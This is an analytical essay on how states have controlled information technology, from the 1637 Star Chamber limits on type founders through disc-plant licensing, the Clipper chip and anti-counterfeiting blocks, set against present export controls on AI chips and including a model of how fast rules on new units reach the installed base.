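# Controlling the makers or policing the devices: how states have restricted information technology, and how AI chips compare

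## Where in a device's life a state can act

Since the early centuries of printing, governments have restricted information technology, meaning the devices people use to copy, send, receive or process information. In 1637 England limited the founders who cast type for London's printers. During the Cold War the United States and its allies kept their most powerful computers away from the Soviet bloc. North Korea polices its citizens' phones, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. These governments' motives have ranged from censorship to military advantage, but they all had to decide at what point in a device's life to act.

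*Control of the makers* acts on the firms that produce or supply a device. It depends on a manufacturing chokepoint, a stage of production or supply with so few firms that acting on them reaches nearly all new units. *Policing of devices* acts on the installed base, the units people have already bought and still use. Either way, officials must choose a unit of control, the thing a rule counts and checks, such as a factory, a data centre, a server or a single chip.

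Makers are easy to regulate because they tend to be few and to have known addresses. But a rule on makers does nothing about devices already sold. Policing can reach those devices, but the state then has to deal with every owner.

### From the toolmaker to the second-hand market

A state can act earliest on the equipment and materials that go into a device's factory. It must identify the inputs that have no ready replacement and control sales by the firms that supply them, some of which are abroad. In *High-Performance Computing* (1994), Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian computer specialists looked for such inputs in the supercomputers of the early 1990s. Software for designing custom chips was a poor target because more than a dozen firms sold it. The technology for manufacturing the chips was still controllable, and the paper recommended making it a high priority. *Computing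 Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds that the supply chain for AI chips is similarly narrow, with a small number of firms dominating design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns. Controls on these inputs work slowly because a factory can go on using the tools it already owns.

At the factory, the state needs a list of producers and some idea of their output. It can cap their number, forbid certain sales or dictate the design. The United States dictated the design of television sets, although it required a feature instead of banning one. It found manufacturers much easier to compel than viewers. In the 1950s most sets could not receive the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band, on which the Federal Communications Commission expected most new stations to broadcast. *The Impact of UHF Promotion*, by the economist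 Douglas Webbink, describes two remedies the Commission pursued. One was to move whole cities to UHF, so that viewers there would have to buy new sets or converters. Viewers and station owners protested, members of Congress from those places took up the complaint, and the Commission agreed to suspend its trials. The other remedy became the All-Channel Television Receiver Law of 1962, which required every new set shipped between states after 30 April 1964 to receive UHF.

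To act at the point of sale, a state needs to know who the buyer is, where the device is going and what it is for. It must compel sellers and shippers to ask, and it often leaves much of the checking to them. Goodman and colleagues credit much of the success of Western export controls to this self-policing, in which reputable firms turned away suspect customers because an illegal sale could bring legal, financial and reputational damage. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* finds the same arrangement well beyond export control, for example in Citibank's publicly mandated audits of call centres for deceptive sales practices. But a seller usually sees only the first buyer, and diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold device to a forbidden user or country, happens after the paperwork is complete.

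Once the device is in use, the state needs to know where it is and what it is doing. It must compel the owner or someone else with continuing access, such as a network operator or a service engineer. Goodman and colleagues separate "hard" controls, which make misuse difficult (locked rooms, restricted passwords, no outside connections), from "soft" ones, which detect it afterwards through usage logs and monitoring. In any scheme of this type, logs can record which programs ran, for whom and for how long, but they cannot by themselves show what problem a user was trying to solve.

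States can also reach devices already in use through software. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* predicts that, as control through internet providers weakens, those who want restrictions will turn to software makers and may ask them to write programs that can be recalled or changed after the user has them. Such a measure combines the two kinds of control, because the state compels a maker, which then acts on devices people already have.

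Resale is the hardest point at which to act. The state would have to learn of transfers between private owners and enforce the rule on people who have no compliance department and may not know the rule exists. Workstations, the powerful desktop computers of the early 1990s, changed hands after only a few years, and Goodman and colleagues call the second-hand market "uncontrollable". Car registries do better largely because a car without a number plate is conspicuous on a public road, whereas nothing similar exposes an unregistered computer in a back room.

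### The features that differ between technologies

Whether a point of control is workable depends on the device. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart studied this in 1995 as "controllability", the degree to which officials can track a device and enforce rules on its use at tolerable cost. Six features account for most of the differences between devices.

| Feature | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
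| Number of suppliers | How many firms a state must compel to reach nearly all new units | A town with one petrol station can ration fuel at the pump. |
| Unit cost | The price of the smallest unit that gives a user the restricted capability | A child can buy a harmonica from pocket money, but not a grand piano. |
| Number in use | The size of the installed base | A harbourmaster can list every ferry; nobody can list every bicycle. |
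| Detectability | How likely an inspector is to find a device, or notice its use, at a tolerable cost | Neighbours hear a drum kit through the wall and never notice a chess set. |
| Substitutability | How easily a user gets the same capability from something the rule does not cover | A cook who runs out of butter fries in oil. |
| Hold after sale | The continuing power of a maker, network or state over a sold device, through servicing, updates or required connections | A mobile network can cut off a stolen phone, but nobody can cut off a stolen hammer. |

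Expensive machines sell in small numbers, which makes them easy to track. In the early 1990s Intel had shipped only 300 to 400 of its parallel supercomputers, and Goodman and colleagues thought it relatively easy to keep track of where each high-end system was. Manufacturers sold nearly half a million workstations a year. Their paper recommended significantly loosening controls on any technology that had sold 100,000 units or more, unless there were compelling reasons not to. High prices also limited access. Few Russian organisations could afford workstations at tens of thousands of dollars each, and the paper considered this, together with poor technical support, a greater barrier than export rules.

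The features also depend on the unit of control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls large-scale AI work detectable because it often needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. A single chip in a suitcase can't be detected that way. Cost depends on the unit too. A workstation was cheap compared with a supercomputer, but IBM advertised that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, so the relevant price was that of the cluster.

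### What counts as success

A useful yardstick must measure what happened to users. The first measure is the share of targets that did without the capability, where targets are only the people or states that the rule was supposed to keep from it. A rule aimed at one foreign weapons laboratory may therefore succeed or fail regardless of whether it inconveniences millions of ordinary buyers.

The next quantity is the delay won, the time between when the intended users got the capability and when they would have got it without the rule. Nobody observes the second date, so any figure for the delay is an estimate. The estimate is still worth making because states can rarely deny a technology permanently when leading-edge products become ordinary within a few years. In the early 1990s a new generation of workstations appeared every two or three years, and users often considered five-year-old equipment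 obsolete. A buyer who got a machine three years late was therefore at least one generation behind. The value of a delay depends on its purpose. A censor who holds up a pamphlet until after an election gets most of what he wants, but delaying a weapons programme by three years helps only if the state imposing the delay uses the time.

Restrictions also burden lawful users, who may pay higher prices, lose functions, fill in forms or submit to searches. Their suppliers may lose sales.

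This measure leaves out whether a law survived. A rule can stay on the books because officials have stopped enforcing it or because nobody wants the machines it restricts any more, and a repealed rule may have gained lawmakers exactly the time they hoped for. Even widespread compliance can mislead. Eight years after Congress passed the All-Channel Law, it was still in force and had put UHF tuners into more than half of American television homes. But one of its purposes was to rescue UHF stations, and its record there was poor. The share of them reporting a profit rose from 57.3% in 1962 to 65.5% in 1965, then fell to 44.9% in 1968. The number of commercial UHF stations doubled from 88 in 1964 to 182 in 1970, but Webbink notes that the shortage of channels on the older band may explain this at least as well as the law does. He also thought that direct subsidies would have worked better at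 a lower real cost to society.

### How fast a rule on new units reaches the installed base

Control of the makers always leaves the old units behind, so its effect depends on how quickly new ones replace or outnumber them. Suppose that N units exist on the day a rule takes effect, that none of them complies, and that every unit sold from then on does. Owners retire units at a rate r, so after t years N × e^(−rt) of the old ones remain. Meanwhile the total stock grows at a rate g, to N × e^(gt). Dividing the old units by the total gives their share:

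**share of old units = e^(−(r+g)t)**

Both rates are continuous, so a stock that grows to 2.3 times its size in a year has g = ln 2.3, or about 0.83. A unit counts as retired when it stops working or is scrapped, so one that passes to a second owner is still in the stock.

If the stock is static (g = 0) and owners retire units at r = 0.1, half of the old units remain after about seven years. AI chips are an example of a fast-growing stock. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware, estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If we measure units in computing power rather than chips and assume r = 0.2, the old units make up about 36% of the stock after one year and 13% after two.

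| Years after the rule | Static stock (r = 0.1): old units as share of total | Growing stock (r = 0.2, 2.3-fold a year): old units as share of total | Growing stock: old units left, as share of their original number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 36% | 82% |
| 2 | 82% | 13% | 67% |
| 5 | 61% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 7 | 50% | under 0.1% | 25% |

The value of 2.3 is fairly cautious. Epoch AI estimates growth across all major chip designers at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would leave the old units with 25% after one year. It separately estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which would leave them with 27%. Growth may have slowed since the boom of 2023. In a late October 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth in sales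 matches growth in the stock only after sales growth has held steady for some time.

Televisions and cars behave much more like the static case. According to Webbink's figures, the share of American television homes without a UHF set fell from 90.4% in 1964 to 45.1% in 1969, which corresponds to r + g of about 0.14. This slightly overstates the law's effect, because a home counted as converted once it bought one new set, even if its other sets could not receive UHF. American regulators have required electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, on new light vehicles since September 2011. In 2023 a fifth of registered vehicles still came from models that did not offer it, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), and the institute expects that share to fall to 5% only in 2034.

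Cars also show a weakness in the formula, which treats r as constant. Owners scrap old cars at a higher rate than new ones, so r depends on the age of the cars in use and can drift over time. The average American passenger vehicle is now 12.8 years old, and the National Safety Council reports that this average has risen 10.3% over ten years. A restriction could itself lower r further, because owners have a reason to keep an old device running if it does more than a new one.

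In the growing stock, old units lose share mainly because new ones are added. The number of old units falls only at rate r. Nvidia's Volta generation of chips lost share this way without any government rule. Epoch AI estimates that Volta chips supplied 95% of the computing power in the stock of Nvidia chips in the third quarter of 2020, 41% a year later and 15% the year after that, while their combined power barely changed. By the end of 2024 they supplied 2% of the total, with roughly three-quarters of their peak power still in place.

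Which of the two numbers matters more depends on what the state fears. If the danger is falling behind a rival who has the newest equipment, the share matters more. If a fixed amount of the technology is enough to do the harm, as one hidden press is enough to print a pamphlet, old units stay as dangerous as they were, and only retirement or policing removes them.

If leakage lets a tenth of new units escape the rule, the non-complying share can never fall below a tenth. In the fast-growing example, that share would be about 21% after two years, compared with 13% without leakage. The whole stock would by then be more than five times its original size, so the world would have about 13% more non-complying computing power than on the day the rule began.

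## Licensing the makers: type founders and disc factories

Leakage is easiest to limit when officials know every maker by name. On 11 July 1637 the Star Chamber, an English court of royal councillors and judges, named twenty master printers and four founders of printing type. Apart from the King's printers and those of the two universities, no one else could lawfully practise either trade. In the 1990s and 2000s several Asian governments licensed the factories that pressed CDs and DVDs, hoping to stop pirate copies. The printing scheme ended for political reasons, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber. Disc licensing stayed in force, but much of the copying moved out of the factories and onto cheap recorders.

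### Why the court counted founders

Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637* gives all thirty-three articles of the decree, which regulated equipment and labour as closely as books. Most master printers could keep two presses, and those who had served as master or upper warden of the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's book trade, could keep three. The twenty master printers could therefore own a total of between 40 and 60 presses. Each could train one to three apprentices, depending on rank, and had to give the Crown a £300 bond not to print unlicensed books.

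The court also required joiners and carpenters who built presses, smiths who forged the iron parts and founders who cast type to tell the Stationers' Company who had placed an order before they started work on it. Landlords had to report any room they let for printing, and anyone importing type had to give the same notice as the toolmakers. Founders were the only toolmakers whose numbers the court capped. It could hardly have capped carpenters and smiths, who worked in every town and could build a press together.

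Making type took much rarer skills. A founder cut each character on a steel punch, struck the punch into copper to make a matrix, and cast metal letters from the matrix. Arthur Nicholls, one of the four founders, described the work in a complaint to Archbishop Laud around the time of the decree. For one kind of letter, he spent nine months cutting the 200 or so punches and matrices, six weeks casting, and another two months on trials. He valued a set of 400 Greek punches and matrices at £150, but the printers had paid him only £80. An outlaw printer could order a press from a village carpenter, but few people could supply him with new type.

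Type could also incriminate its user, because printers recognised one another's letters on the page. In 1589 investigators looking for the printer of the Marprelate tracts, which attacked the English bishops, identified Robert Waldegrave's type. But a limit on founders could not stop printers from hiding type they already had, and type was easier to hide than a press. When officials destroyed Waldegrave's press and type in 1588, he saved one set of letters in a box under his cloak. Another printer, Roger Ward, kept a press in a tailor's house and his type in a hen house. Searchers found both in 1590, and about six months later they seized another of his presses at Hammersmith.

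### A guild as the police force

The Company's officers could search any house or shop whenever they saw fit. Anyone not on the list who worked a press faced the pillory and a whipping through London. The arrangement gave the Crown cheap inspectors who knew the trade and protected the Company's monopolies. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637*, cites historians who hold that the Company promoted the decree, and that all but two of its new provisions served the London stationers' monopolies. But Clegg (2009), in *The printers and press control in the 1630s*, notes that scholars still dispute the decree's origin and purpose.

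The guild's interests overlapped only partly with the Crown's. Members of the Company had more reason to hunt for an illegal edition of a profitable schoolbook, which cost one of them money, than for a seditious pamphlet, which usually cost them nothing.

The limits also drove some people in the trade to break the law. The decree blamed much of the "secret Printing in Corners" on a lack of regular work for journeymen, the trained printers who worked for wages. It therefore required a master printer to take on at least one idle journeyman if the Company brought him one, even if he didn't need the help. Company officers who refused to help a journeyman find work could go to prison. Founders were short of money too. Nicholls wrote that casting type could not support his family and asked for permission to print as well. A licensed maker who can't earn a living from his trade has a strong reason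 to sell to anyone who pays.

Limits on English type founders could not stop readers from buying books printed abroad. According to figures from Clegg that Deazley quotes, books from continental presses averaged 31 a year in the five years before 1621, then reached 59 in 1621 as a war on the Continent drew English readers to foreign news. To limit this supply, the decree banned the import of any English-language book. It required all other foreign books to land at London, where a bishop's chaplain and the Company's officers would watch the bales being opened.

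The decree's effect on illegal printing over its four years is hard to judge because there is no reliable count of secret presses. The scheme ended in July 1641, when the Long Parliament, then in conflict with Charles I, abolished the Star Chamber and the High Commission, the church court that shared in enforcement. It ended because it lost the courts that punished offenders, not because a cheap replacement for metal type had appeared or founders had become too numerous to watch.

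Later events help to separate the effects of the political collapse from the weaknesses of the controls. The lapse in enforcement let the trade triple to about sixty printers over the next two decades. Parliament then modelled the Licensing Act of 1662 on the decree and again allowed only four founders, but the trade did not shrink. According to a petition from working printers, there were seventy printing houses by about 1665.

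The limit on founders appears to have held throughout the life of the Act, although the printer Joseph Moxon wrote in 1683 that founders had grown "very many". The Company did monitor them, and in 1685 it withheld a dividend from the founder Godfrey Head until he accounted for the type he was casting. But the Act expired in 1695, and the number of founders seldom exceeded four in the eighteenth century, even without a legal limit. The trade could support only about that many, so the law did little to keep the number low.

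### Marking every disc with its factory

A factory makes a CD by pressing plastic against a stamper, a metal plate that carries the recording in relief. The stamper comes from a master disc, which only specialised plants could produce. One pressing line can make millions of copies a year, so in the mid-1990s a government could hope to stop much of the CD piracy by monitoring a limited number of factories.

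*Effective Practices for Regulations Related to Optical Disc Production* (2003), which the United States submitted to APEC, a forum of Pacific governments, describes how the licensing schemes worked. A plant needed a renewable licence for a fixed address. It had to check that customers held the rights to what they ordered, keep production records and a sample of every title, and admit unannounced inspectors. Governments also licensed imports and exports of disc-making machinery. Hong Kong's *Prevention of Copyright Piracy Ordinance* has confined licensed makers to approved premises since 1998.

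The schemes relied on the source identification (SID) code, which the recording industry's international federation, IFPI, developed with the electronics company Philips. The plant put its code on the mould, which then stamped it on every disc. Pirates could leave the code off, but in 1996 China declared any disc on sale without a code illegal, so an inspector at a market stall could seize one without first working out who owned the music.

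Investigators could also trace some uncoded discs, much as earlier investigators had traced Waldegrave's letters. According to IFPI's *The Recording Industry 2005 Commercial Piracy Report* (2005), the federation's laboratory compared discs under a microscope with samples from known moulds, and had by then linked pirate discs to 198 plants in 40 countries. It found discs from Pakistan in 46 countries. Pakistan exported at least 230 million pirate discs in 2004, and in May 2005 the authorities closed five of the country's nine known plants.

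### What the closures achieved

China cracked down on disc piracy in 1996 under an American threat of trade sanctions. The country had only seven plants that made master discs, and closures doubled the price of a master from $500 to $1,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Have Doubts on Piracy Crackdown*. *People's Republic Of China Implementation Of The 1995 Intellectual Property Rights Agreement* (1996), an American government statement from June of that year, records that China had closed fifteen factories with a capacity of 30 to 50 million discs a year. China had also banned new plants and unapproved imports of presses, and stationed inspectors in every factory around the clock. American officials asked the ambassadors of Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Sweden to help stop shipments of presses, which would have moved the control one step further up the supply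 chain.

Those officials were defending an agreement they had just made, and it had large gaps. The Los Angeles Times' *China Averts U.S. Sanctions by Going After CD Pirates* reported that the officials knew of thirty plants making pirate discs under licences from local governments, and that fewer than half had closed. A licence is a weak control if the authority that issues it wants the factory to stay open. Three of the fifteen closed factories had operated underground, and the Americans had learned of the underground network only four months before.

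IFPI's estimates of the share of recordings sold that were pirated suggest that results varied widely. In China the share was 90% in 1999 and 85% in 2004. In Hong Kong it fell from 70% to 50% in 1999, according to IFPI's *Music Piracy Report 2000* (2000), and by 2004 it was between 10% and 24%. Malaysia closed nine illegal plants between 2001 and July 2003, but pirate copies still outsold lawful ones there in 2004. These figures come from an industry that was lobbying for stricter enforcement, so the direction of change is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

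Hong Kong licensed disc factories, but its customs officers were still policing the streets on a large scale, so it is difficult to say how much of its success the licences explain. IFPI attributed the fall in 1999 to new laws and to raids on shops that sold pirate discs. A Hong Kong government yearbook, *Commerce and Industry*, records 119 licensed disc and stamper factories and 8,712 copyright piracy cases in a single year.

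There were also far more disc factories than type founders. IFPI knew of 660 CD plants in 1999. IIPA's *Estimated Optical Disc Production Capacity in 80 Countries/Territories* (2007), from an alliance of American copyright industries, counted 1,077 plants with 8,928 production lines in 2006, including plants that made blank discs. It estimated their capacity at nearly 32 billion discs a year, but for most countries it assumed 3.5 million discs per line. Much of the capacity was lawful. Many of Hong Kong's plants filled legal orders, although in 1999 Hong Kong could make 2.8 billion discs a year against legitimate demand of 140 million.

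Equipment prices kept households out of disc pressing but not organised crime. The Taiwanese company Prodisc and its partners invested $70 million in a Chinese plant that opened with 30 lines, according to CDRinfo's *Prodisc opens CD-R disc factory in China* (2003). That is about $2.3 million per line, far below the cost of building an AI chip factory. Prodisc's plant made blank discs, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of pressing. In 1999 police raided underground plants in the Netherlands, the Philippines and Paraguay. Syndicates based in Hong Kong ran the two in Paraguay, which could press about 50 million CDs a year. Factories could also move, as many did from Ukraine to Russia, according to Stereophile's *Over 1 Billion Served*.

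Enforcement grew but remained small beside the industry. Authorities shut down 42 pirate lines in 2001, 71 in 2002 and 87 in 2004. Those 87 equalled about 1% of the lines that IIPA counted worldwide a year later. In 2002, authorities seized only one finished disc for every twenty that pirates sold, according to IFPI figures reported in Pinsent Masons' *Sales of pirated music CDs top one billion units*.

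### From the factory to the home computer

Anyone with a computer and a disc burner can make a copy on a recordable disc, or CD-R, without a master, a stamper or a pressing line. IFPI's figures for pirate music sales show when sellers switched to CD-Rs.

| Year | Pirate discs pressed in factories (millions) | Pirate discs burned on CD-R (millions) | Burned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 450 | at least 60 | at least 12% |
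| 2000 | about 490 | about 150 | 23% |
| 2001 | about 500 | 450 | 47% |
| 2004 | 575 | 560 | 49% |

Two of the rows include figures calculated by subtraction. CDRinfo (2002) reported IFPI's finding that sales of burned pirate discs tripled to 450 million in 2001, which implies about 150 million in 2000. IFPI later put all pirate discs at 640 million for 2000 and 950 million for 2001, and subtracting the burned discs gives the factory figures. On these numbers, the change came mainly in 2000 and 2001, within about three years of Hong Kong's licensing law. Burned discs accounted for nearly all the growth in piracy in 2001.

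The shift to burned discs probably owes more to the low cost of burning than to licensing, though licensing may have hastened it. IIPA wrote in 2007 that better regulation of factories had helped make burning almost the largest threat from physical copies. But if regulation had been the main cause, factory piracy should have fallen as burning grew, and instead it was higher in 2004 than in 1999.

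The table covers only copies that pirates sold, but people also burned discs for themselves and their friends. In Britain, sales of blank CDs for burning music rose 32% to 176 million in 2002, according to Pinsent Masons' *Digital piracy flourishing says BPI*. The BPI, the British record companies' trade body, thought home-burned CDs could overtake shop-bought ones by the end of 2004.

Police also went after burners, which was much harder than going after factory lines, as the seizures of 2004 show. They took 28,350 burners, with an estimated capacity of 800 million discs a year, and 87 factory lines with a capacity of 380 million. One line could make as many discs as about 155 burners, and each burner was small enough to hide in an office or a flat. Copy limits built into recorders, by contrast, targeted the burner's maker rather than its owner.

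Factories still made the blank discs, with Taiwan as the largest supplier, so a manufacturing chokepoint remained, but it was much less useful than the old one. A pressed disc already had its music on it when it left the factory, so an inspector could compare the title with the customer's licence. A blank disc could hold family photographs or a stolen album, and a code on it would identify only the maker of the blank. Paraguay therefore tried to control the trade in blanks, and in 2004 it revoked 57 import permits held by suspected front companies. About 250 million blanks a year were still entering the country, most of them bound for pirates in neighbouring states.

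File sharing then removed the need for a disc. Hong Kong still had 90 disc plants when IIPA's *2007 Special 301 Report* (2007) described an explosion in illegal file sharing there. Enforcers now had to find individual users, and in January 2006 a court ordered four internet providers to identify 22 people who had uploaded music.

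## Restrictions built in at the factory

A government can also let anyone buy a device but require the manufacturer to limit what it does. Every unit then carries the limit, so officials don't have to find the owners. This works only if the device can detect the forbidden use and buyers can't easily get the same function from an unrestricted product. American authorities tried this approach with digital music recorders in 1992 and with telephone encryption in 1993. Central banks did the same with colour copiers, printers and image software, and in 2021 the chip designer Nvidia limited its own graphics cards, though no law required it.

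### One generation of copies

A cassette copied from another cassette picks up hiss, and each further copy sounds worse. Digital recorders, which reached consumers in the 1980s, could make thousands of near-perfect copies in a chain from one CD, each copied from the last. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which barred anyone from making, importing or distributing a digital audio recorder in the United States unless it had the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) or an equivalent. Manufacturers and importers also had to pay royalties on the machines.

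A recorder with SCMS reads codes, carried with the music, that indicate whether the music is under copyright and whether the source is an original or a copy. The machine records from an original and marks the result as a copy, but it will not record from a marked copy of copyrighted music. The owner of a CD can therefore make any number of copies from the disc, but nobody can use such a recorder to copy those copies.

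The Act covered only recorders that manufacturers designed or marketed mainly for copying music, such as digital tape machines. Personal computers could also copy music, but they did not need SCMS because their main purpose was to run programs and store data.

This gap led to a lawsuit over the Rio, an early portable player for MP3 files, which hold music in about a twelfth of the space it takes up on a CD. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), whose members controlled about 90% of the country's recorded music, asked the courts to stop Diamond Multimedia from making and selling the player because it lacked SCMS. Diamond won. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) reasoned that the Act dealt with copies of objects that hold only sound, such as CDs and tapes, whereas the Rio took its music from a computer's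 hard drive, which also holds programs and other data.

The trial judge had warned that this reading would make the Act ineffective, since any recorder could avoid the rule by taking its music from a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but thought Congress had created the loophole on purpose. He also doubted that SCMS would have achieved anything in the Rio. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, and the system's technical rules required recorders to treat uncoded music as an original. The Rio could not send its files to any other machine, so in his view it already allowed less copying than SCMS would have.

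The Act did little to prevent piracy, because its rule did not cover the home computers that took over much of the copying. It worked better as a settlement between the record companies and the public. According to the Senate's report, the Act's purpose was to secure people's right to record music for private use. The Act protected people who did so without commercial motive.

Closing the gap would have been much harder than putting SCMS into tape machines. Congress would have had to require every computer to examine the files it copied and identify the songs. Offices and laboratories that never handled music would have paid for this too.

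### An encryption chip with a spare key

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls so well that nobody could feasibly listen in. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts what followed from the viewpoint of a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The government worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, hurriedly designed an alternative, known as the Clipper chip. Officials persuaded AT&T to put the chip in its device and promised to buy a significant number of the new units. These sold for more than $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the original model.

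Clipper encrypted each call with a new session key. Before two chips could communicate, each sent a data field containing a copy of that key, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. Two government agencies each held one part of the chip's unique key, an arrangement called key escrow. To listen to a call, the police would record it together with the data field, use the field to identify the chip, and ask both agencies for their parts. With both parts, the police could recover the session key and decrypt the call. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field that passed a validity check.

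The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the system a federal standard in February 1994, under the title *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). Two months later Blaze drafted a paper on a flaw he had found while experimenting with a related device that the NSA had lent him. The validity check was too weak to guarantee that the field contained the real key. A modified device could therefore encrypt a call with an ordinary Clipper telephone while sending a field that the police could not use. The *New York Times* ran the story at the top of its front page. NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic design objective, and pointed out that private use was voluntary.

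Clipper probably failed more because it was voluntary than because of the flaw. American law let people encrypt their calls and files as strongly as they wished, so a criminal had no reason to choose the one product that the government had said it would be able to read. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann had already released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program that let anyone with a computer strongly encrypt e-mail and files, though not telephone calls, without a special chip. Blaze argues that Clipper would have failed even with a sound design, because it required expensive hardware for something that software could increasingly do at almost no cost. Only AT&T ever made a full product based on the system.

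Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, studied encryption alongside nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, and concluded that non-physical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. Clipper was an attempt to tie encryption to a physical object, a chip that would be made by one licensed company, Mykotronx. The government could therefore fully control the manufacture of Clipper chips, but it still had no control over encryption in general.

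The government's real leverage over manufacturers was its export law, which treated encryption as a munition. A company could sell strong encryption at home, but needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The government planned to exempt Clipper products from this requirement. Few companies wanted to make one version of a product for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else, so many left strong encryption out. Clipper had effectively failed by 1996, and by the end of the decade the government had given up on its successors and relaxed the export rules. If anything delayed the spread of encryption in those years, it was the export licence, and the delay harmed lawful users. Blaze notes that engineers laid the foundations of the web in the same period, and that its users have had weak security ever since as a result.

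The feared harm to policing was slow to appear. According to the wiretap report that Blaze cites, American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never prevented them from recovering the evidence. They could often get the conversation, or the key, from a computer at one end. The count leaves out wiretaps that investigators didn't request because they expected encryption to defeat them, and it predates the messaging services that encrypt everything by default. Nvidia cited Clipper in 2025 when it opposed proposals to build remote controls into AI chips.

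### Machines that recognise money

In the 1860s, the American government first tried to stop counterfeiters by limiting access to printing equipment. Genuine notes got their distinctive feel from intaglio printing, which forces paper into an engraved plate under high pressure, and very few people had the presses for it. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), a study by American scientific advisers, traces modern restrictions on copiers and printers back to this policy.

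The first colour copiers were nearly as scarce as the presses. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) found that only two companies offered them in 1985, at more than $40,000 a machine. About 30,000 colour copiers were in use in the United States by 1992. Even in 1996, Canon had 63% of the American market and Xerox about 18%, according to Washington Technology's *Color Printers and Copiers Begin to Morph* (1996). Officials who wanted the machines changed could therefore reach most of the market through two firms.

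Copier makers adopted a tracing measure first. Their machines printed a pattern of very small dots on each copy, which investigators could use to identify the machine that made it. A Secret Service official told a congressional hearing that manufacturers did this voluntarily and that it had been "quite effective" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Counterfeiting Using Personal Computers*, 1998). Tracing helps the police after a banknote has been copied, but does not stop the machine from copying it. Detection goes further, because the machine recognises certain features of a banknote and blocks the copy.

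Cheap colour printers made counterfeiting a much larger problem. The National Research Council warned in 1993 that colour printers were a far greater threat than copiers because they cost less and worked with ordinary computers. Americans bought 121,000 colour printers of the relevant kinds in 1991, and market forecasters expected annual sales of nearly 2.5 million by 1995. In 1998 a Secret Service specialist demonstrated counterfeiting to Congress with a $350 printer and a $129 scanner.

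In May 2000 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) industrial countries authorised a system to deter counterfeiting with personal computers, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG). The CBCDG, which now has 36 central banks as members, developed the technology. The trade publication Currency News says one part of the system is a digital watermark from the company Digimarc, which central banks build into a note's artwork. Scanners and programs that recognise the watermark in an image stop the user from capturing or reproducing the note. The CBCDG says the system does not track what people do with their computers.

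No law made manufacturers install the central banks' anti-counterfeiting code. The banks gave it away, and Adobe put it into the Photoshop CS image editor in October 2003, as Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported. The Federal Reserve would not say how many other companies had adopted the code, because it had promised them confidentiality. Manufacturers were under some pressure to adopt it, since CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions that a number of countries were considering legislation, import restrictions and preferences in government purchasing.

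Some equipment did not have these blocks. Professional counterfeiters used offset presses, which print from plates and don't check the image. People also kept printers, scanners and software they had bought before manufacturers adopted detection. The National Research Council thought the blocks undoubtedly deterred casual counterfeiters but would not stop a determined one.

### What the counterfeiting figures can show

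The most common account of digital counterfeiting in the United States is that it grew very quickly. *Deterrence Fact Sheet*, a US government publication, reports that under 1% of detected counterfeits were digitally produced in 1995 and nearly 40% in 2002. The National Research Council gives 54% for 2005, and Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) gives nearly 60% for fiscal 2013.

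The first of those figures probably leaves out colour copiers. Counterfeiters made between $6 million and $8 million of fake notes on office copiers in 1992, and in 1993 the Secret Service counted only $20 million of counterfeits entering circulation nationwide. Counterfeiting on copiers is very unlikely to have fallen to almost nothing by 1995. The Secret Service's separate figures for inkjet printers allow a fairer comparison.

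| Fiscal year | Inkjet counterfeits passed in the US | Share of all counterfeits |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $0.17 million | 0.5% |
| 1997 | $6.1 million | 19% |
| 1998 (first five months) | $7.2 million | 43% |
| 2005 | $29.2 million | 52% |

The steepest rise in inkjet counterfeiting came before 1998, five years before Photoshop had its detection code. At the pace of early 1998, counterfeiters would have passed about $17 million in inkjet notes that year. The 2005 total was about 70% higher, but the value of genuine dollars in circulation had grown by about 60% since fiscal 1997. Inkjet counterfeiting therefore seems to have levelled off relative to the amount of cash at about the time millions of households were buying the printers. Software detection cannot explain a change that began so early. New banknotes may explain part of it. From 1996 the Treasury issued notes with watermarks and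 colour-shifting ink, which home printers could not reproduce, and in 1998 it issued a redesigned $20 note, the denomination most often counterfeited at home.

The digital share rose from nearly 40% in 2002, before the software block, to 54% in 2005, after it. This share can rise simply because counterfeiters stop using other tools, so the increase doesn't show that the block did harm. In the early 1990s about 90% of fake dollars came from offset printing. By 2005 domestic offset presses accounted for only $2.3 million of the $56.2 million in fake dollars passed in the United States, although foreign ones supplied another $21.2 million.

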